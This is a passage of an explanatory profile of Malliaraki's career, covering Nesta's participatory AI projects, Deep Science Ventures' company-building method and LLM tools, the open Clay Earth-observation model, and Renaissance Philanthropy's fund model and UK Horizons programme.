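People can also take part without gaining any power. The food-sharing project in the table built a model of each participant's preferences and combined the models in a vote that gave the most weight to the charity's own representatives. In tests on past data, the algorithm shared food more equally without losing efficiency, so the participants did get something for their effort.

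Berditchevskaia, Peach and Malliaraki concede that their four levels "say little" about power. They argue that participation at any level can be meaningful if it can change the technology, and that this will take "significant humility from those who currently hold power". Humility is a weak safeguard because it relies on the goodwill of the people it is supposed to restrain. Their Wikipedia example suggests a stronger one. Spanish-language editors found an error in their model and withdrew it without having to rely on the engineers' humility.

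A related objection is that organisations use participation to make their decisions look legitimate. Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, describe a "participatory turn" in AI and warn that organisations can co-opt it. The Nesta paper had similarly noted a year earlier that the label often serves to justify "political agendas that are not open to change". Its main remedy is for practitioners to be honest about how much participants can alter, but an organisation that only wants approval for decisions it has already made can also answer the five questions. The changes participants made are more informative. In Nepal and Cameroon, they had some real influence over the models but no control over whether the project went ahead.

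Nesta later tested whether residents could help make that kind of decision. In November 2024 it began work in Antakya, a Turkish city that earthquakes had devastated the year before, on a Red Cross tool that finds damaged buildings in satellite images. Nesta's *How to manage AI risks* describes two workshops in which 24 residents watched short animations about the tool and its limitations, questioned experts and voted. About 92% supported using it in future disasters. Their top priorities for making it safer were staff training and continued monitoring of its effects.

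The workshops are good evidence that people without technical training can discuss a specific AI tool sensibly. One participant with only a primary education said they could now explain AI to others. The workshops are much weaker evidence that participation improves aid, because the group was small, Nesta designed both the process and the materials, and the residents judged a description of the tool, not its results in an emergency.

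Nesta used residents' views in a prototype safety label, which recommends whether to use the AI tool. But the aid workers it spoke to couldn't see their organisations adopting such a label without pilots led by large agencies or strong support from donors. Residents will have little influence if agencies can choose not to ask for their advice.

Others have worked on getting tools past the prototype stage. *Operationalizing AI for Good* (2025) describes how researchers deployed a model with Insecurity Insight, which supplies data and analysis to aid agencies, and how to maintain it with limited resources. Nesta's projects in Nepal and Cameroon left out deployment and maintenance. Insecurity Insight is a specialist organisation, though, so the project doesn't fill the gap that the 2021 paper found in co-creation with affected people. CDAC Network's *How-to note* now gives agencies practical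 advice on such co-creation, but still treats unequal power and limited resources as central difficulties.

Nesta has also applied the approach to British public services. It and the UK government's Incubator for AI developed an assessment that measures public confidence in particular AI tools and includes advice for officials on how to address people's concerns. Nesta doesn't list Malliaraki on the team for its participatory AI work.

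## Later roles in science ventures and research philanthropy

By about 2022 Malliaraki had joined Deep Science Ventures (DSV), a venture studio that starts companies in therapeutics, agriculture, climate and computing. Dominic Falcão, a founding director, explained the firm's method in an interview on Lux Capital's podcast *The Orthogonal Bet* in about 2024. He and his co-founder had worked in the office that commercialises research at Imperial College London, where he estimated that each new company took roughly $50 million of research funding. Scientists there typically made a discovery and then spent years looking for a use for it. Falcão and his co-founder set up DSV in 2016 to work in the opposite direction.

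### How Deep Science Ventures starts a company

A DSV team begins with a result it wants for society, such as limiting peak warming, and works out what any solution would have to achieve. For example, a machine that removes carbon dioxide from the air has to stay below an energy limit to be useful at scale, whatever technology it uses. The team arranges these requirements in a graph that shows competing routes to the goal, then checks which routes are possible with current technology.

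If a route looks impossible, the team tries to find out why. A new combination of known parts might remove the obstacle, and competitors who have dismissed the route are unlikely to be working on it. If the obstacle needs new science, DSV may send the question to a research agency or a philanthropist. If a solution would work but never make money, it may become a non-profit.

According to Falcão, most other studios license their technology from universities, while DSV's 30 or so inventors develop most of theirs in-house. The inventors prefer parts that engineers already understand. He argued that combining known parts rarely causes a technology to fail, and that the usual cause is a misunderstood part, which is more likely with a recent discovery. He agreed that basic research needs the opposite approach, with money going to the most uncertain questions.

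Falcão described the requirements graph as "immortal" because new inventions don't make it out of date. This is convincing for physical limits but less so for commercial ones. If electricity gets cheaper or a government raises its carbon price, the cost a carbon removal company has to beat changes, and someone has to update the graph.

### From founders to software

Startup Intros, an online directory, wrongly names Malliaraki as one of DSV's two founders. The same entry gives her title as Head of Founder Community, and *Dominic Falcão*, a profile from the US science policy group FAS, confirms that Falcão was a founding director.

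She later moved from supporting founders to building software, though the two jobs seem to have overlapped. The Org lists her as Head of Product (Knowledge) and says she works on improving the founders' experience and developing products with large language models. The Design Council calls her head of AI products. LF Energy's press release still listed her as head of Programme in August 2023, so she probably took the product job after that.

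Deep Science Ventures (DSV) already had a software version of its method called the Outcomes Graph, a shared database of constraints and possible solutions that staff and founders used when planning a company. The firm published two articles on it in September 2022 and presented it as a way to use the collective intelligence of its scientists, a theme Malliaraki knew well from Nesta.

By the time of the podcast, the firm also had an in-house R&D assistant, whose name is spelled "Elman" in the transcript. It first prompts users for the outcome they want. Falcão hoped that scientists would use such tools to find possible applications for their research, choose one, and see what they would have to change to reach it. He also wanted investors without scientific training to use them. A pension fund could ask what has to be true for a cancer drug company to succeed, and compare a given company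 with its rivals.

Falcão thought language models could eventually help with harder comparisons. If a start-up planned to make its electrochemical carbon capture system ten times larger within a year, for example, a model could look for similar jumps in the history of energy storage, which few people know well enough to compare with carbon capture. He said models should be able to do this but gave no results.

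The obvious danger is that the software makes a plausible mistake. If it gives the wrong energy limit, a team might abandon a good idea or spend a year on a bad one. An experienced chemist could catch the error, but the pension fund probably couldn't, and Falcão particularly wanted to help investors like that.

Falcão didn't mention Malliaraki in the interview. Given her job, she probably worked on Elman or something close to it.

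### The claim about 15 companies

Renaissance Philanthropy credits Malliaraki with developing AI tools that "accelerated scientific invention" and enabled the launch of more than 15 companies. The number is plausible, since DSV has announced many companies in the four fields the biography lists, but it is much less clear that the tools enabled the launches.

DSV was starting companies well before language models could have helped it much. The carbon removal company Parallel Carbon dates from 2021, and DSV announced Xonai, a computing company, in July 2022. The best evidence for its AI tools comes from December 2024, when DSV announced a plan to create a fibrosis company with General Inception. DSV listed the tools among the things it would contribute, but its summary didn't explain what they would do.

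The safest reading is that DSV launched more than 15 companies with some use of tools that Malliaraki helped develop. To show that the tools made a difference, DSV could compare how long its teams took to find a workable idea before and after they had the tools, or check how often specialists later rejected the software's suggestions. Neither check would show whether the companies were any good, because most science companies take years to succeed or fail.

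### Clay

The Design Council also credits Malliaraki with developing the strategy for Clay, an open-source AI model trained on images of the Earth, but doesn't explain what the strategy covered. Her other biographies don't mention Clay.

Clay is a masked autoencoder. Training it to fill in hidden parts of images lets it learn what rivers, fields and roads look like without anyone labelling them. It also uses the time and place of each image, the area each pixel covers, and the wavelengths the sensor recorded, which helps it handle images from different instruments. Development Seed, which helped build Clay, lists drones and aeroplanes as well as satellites as image sources on its project page, *An Open Foundation Model for Earth*.

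Purdue RCAC's *Clay*, a university computing guide, describes three uses for the model:

- It can turn any place and time into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what is there. Similar places get similar numbers, so someone who has found one illegal mine could search for others like it.
- Users can fine-tune it for a task such as classifying crops, by training it further on their own labelled examples.
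- Developers can use it as the base of another model.

The Design Council describes Clay as a way to interact with the Earth "through language". That seems to go beyond the model itself, which works with images and information about them. A user would also need a language model to get answers to typed questions.

The Clay Foundation released Clay's trained weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned, under the same permissive Apache licence as its code. Without the weights, every user would have to pay to train the model again. Sánchez-Andrade Nuño, who leads Clay, argued that companies could build on what he called a "multimillion-dollar starter model". He also said that the team formed a non-profit partly to raise money for maintaining the model. After her survey of open-source projects, Malliaraki would have been well aware of the problem of funding maintenance.

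An open release also lets outsiders check and rebuild the work. Hugging Face's *Clay Foundation Model* describes an independent group's reproduction of version 1.5, built from the public specification. Development Seed acknowledges, though, that such models are hard to use as well as to build.

### How Renaissance Philanthropy's funds work

By late 2025 Malliaraki had moved to Renaissance Philanthropy, a US non-profit that helps wealthy donors fund science. In *The Dream Machine*, a personal account of working there, Constantin explains that the staff help philanthropists turn their goals into more concrete plans.

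Renaissance Philanthropy works mainly through time-limited funds, each with a thesis, an argument about what the money could achieve in a field and why philanthropy is the right way to do it. In *The Fund Model*, the organization compares these funds to venture capital. Donors take the place of investors, and an expert called a field strategist chooses the projects, as a partner in a venture capital firm would. An anchor donor pays for the whole fund or commits enough to attract others. A fund can begin with the thesis, the strategist or the donor.

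This saves donors from hiring their own scientific staff and lets an expert support work that a university or company would consider too risky. The comparison with venture capital is imperfect because venture capitalists eventually find out whether they made money, whereas a philanthropic fund has to rely on the measurable goals in its thesis, which Renaissance Philanthropy itself helps to write. Its LEVI Literacy programme aims to halve the number of struggling readers, which researchers can count, but it would be much harder to tell whether its Arctic Stabilization Initiative had reduced the risk of a climate tipping point.

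Time limits could also add to the maintenance problem, because once a fund that paid for a scientific dataset closes, someone else has to keep the dataset usable. Each thesis must include a plan for sustaining the results after the fund ends, which is sensible, but the plan still depends on finding someone willing to pay.

Tech.eu's *Renaissance Philanthropy reshapes science funding with a new model for innovation* (2026) reported in May that the organisation had mobilised more than $533 million in its first two years. The article closely follows a press release from Renaissance Philanthropy (2026), so it isn't independent confirmation. According to the release, $268 million was for the organisation's own programmes and funds, and it had "unlocked" the other $265 million for third parties. The release doesn't explain how much of the $265 million the third parties would have raised anyway,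 so the $268 million is a better guide to the organisation's size, though it measures money raised, not money spent. The release reports 22 programmes and funds in five countries.

### What research translation means there

Research translation turns research into something people can use, such as a treatment, a product or a company. Renaissance Philanthropy does much of this work in the UK with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds unusually ambitious research. In October 2024, ARIA chose Renaissance Philanthropy as one of nine partners from almost 200 applicants, according to ARIA's own review of the scheme, *One year of Activation Partners* (Shah, 2026).

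The partnership paid for a programme called UK Horizons. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *UK Horizons*, the programme's aims include finding more patient investors, showing scientists routes to impact outside academia, and creating friendlier regulation and stronger markets for new inventions.

One part of it, the Ember fellowship, supports very early ideas. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Meet the Inaugural Ember Cohort* introduces five scientists, including one who wants to focus ultrasound through the skull and another working on artificial mitochondria to restore cells' energy after a stroke. The money, mentoring and training they get are meant to lead to a research project that somebody else would fund, though a usable treatment would still be many years away.

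Another part helps people found "frontier research contractors", organisations that do ambitious engineering for other labs, public agencies and companies. The model is Bolt, Beranek & Newman, the contractor that worked on the early internet. A contractor like this might build a scientific instrument that only 50 labs need. Academics would get few publications from the job, and venture capitalists would consider the market too small. The programme aims to support four teams a year with up to £100,000 each, plus weekly meetings and help with winning contracts.

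The results so far are hard to judge. Shah reports that UK Horizons engaged more than a thousand scientists and that several ARIA-funded teams are now setting up contractors. But ARIA pays for the programme, and engaging scientists is only a first step. Shah gives firmer numbers for another partner, Fifty Years, whose course for 86 scientists and engineers led to 26 companies that raised over £7.5 million. ARIA's *Activation Partners* now describes Renaissance Philanthropy's role as supporting the contractors and training ARIA's own programme directors and technical leads. It doesn't mention Ember, so the partnership may have narrowed.

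### Malliaraki's post and its connection to policy

Renaissance Philanthropy lists Malliaraki as R&D Translation Manager but doesn't name her programme. Her job title fits UK Horizons best, but she shouldn't get credit for its best-known parts. Eric Gilliam leads the contractor programme, and Renaissance Philanthropy's *Antonia Theodorakopoulou* identifies another colleague as the manager of the UK fellowships.

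In May 2025 Malliaraki's former employer, DSV, began working with Renaissance Philanthropy on technologies for surviving climate emergencies. In March 2026 the two announced a plan to start companies that make crops more resilient. Malliaraki would be well suited to that work, but neither organisation has publicly linked her to it.

She doesn't seem to have published essays or given recorded talks in 2025 or 2026, so her opinion of the fund model is unknown. There is no sign that she has changed jobs.

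At DSV, a private firm, Malliaraki worked in community and product management, and her Clay work was strategy for a non-profit. Her job at Renaissance Philanthropy is closer to science policy (how governments fund, regulate and use research) than to programme management. UK Horizons tests new ways for a public agency to support scientists, and Gilliam told ARIA that agencies in other governments had asked about similar programmes. It is unclear from her title whether Malliaraki helps design such schemes or mainly keeps projects on schedule.

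Malliaraki's clearest policy post would be a senior research fellowship at University College London's Department of Science, Technology, Engineering and Public Policy, but it is unconfirmed. Only The Org lists it, without a date or research topic, and neither Renaissance Philanthropy nor the Design Council mentions it in her biography.
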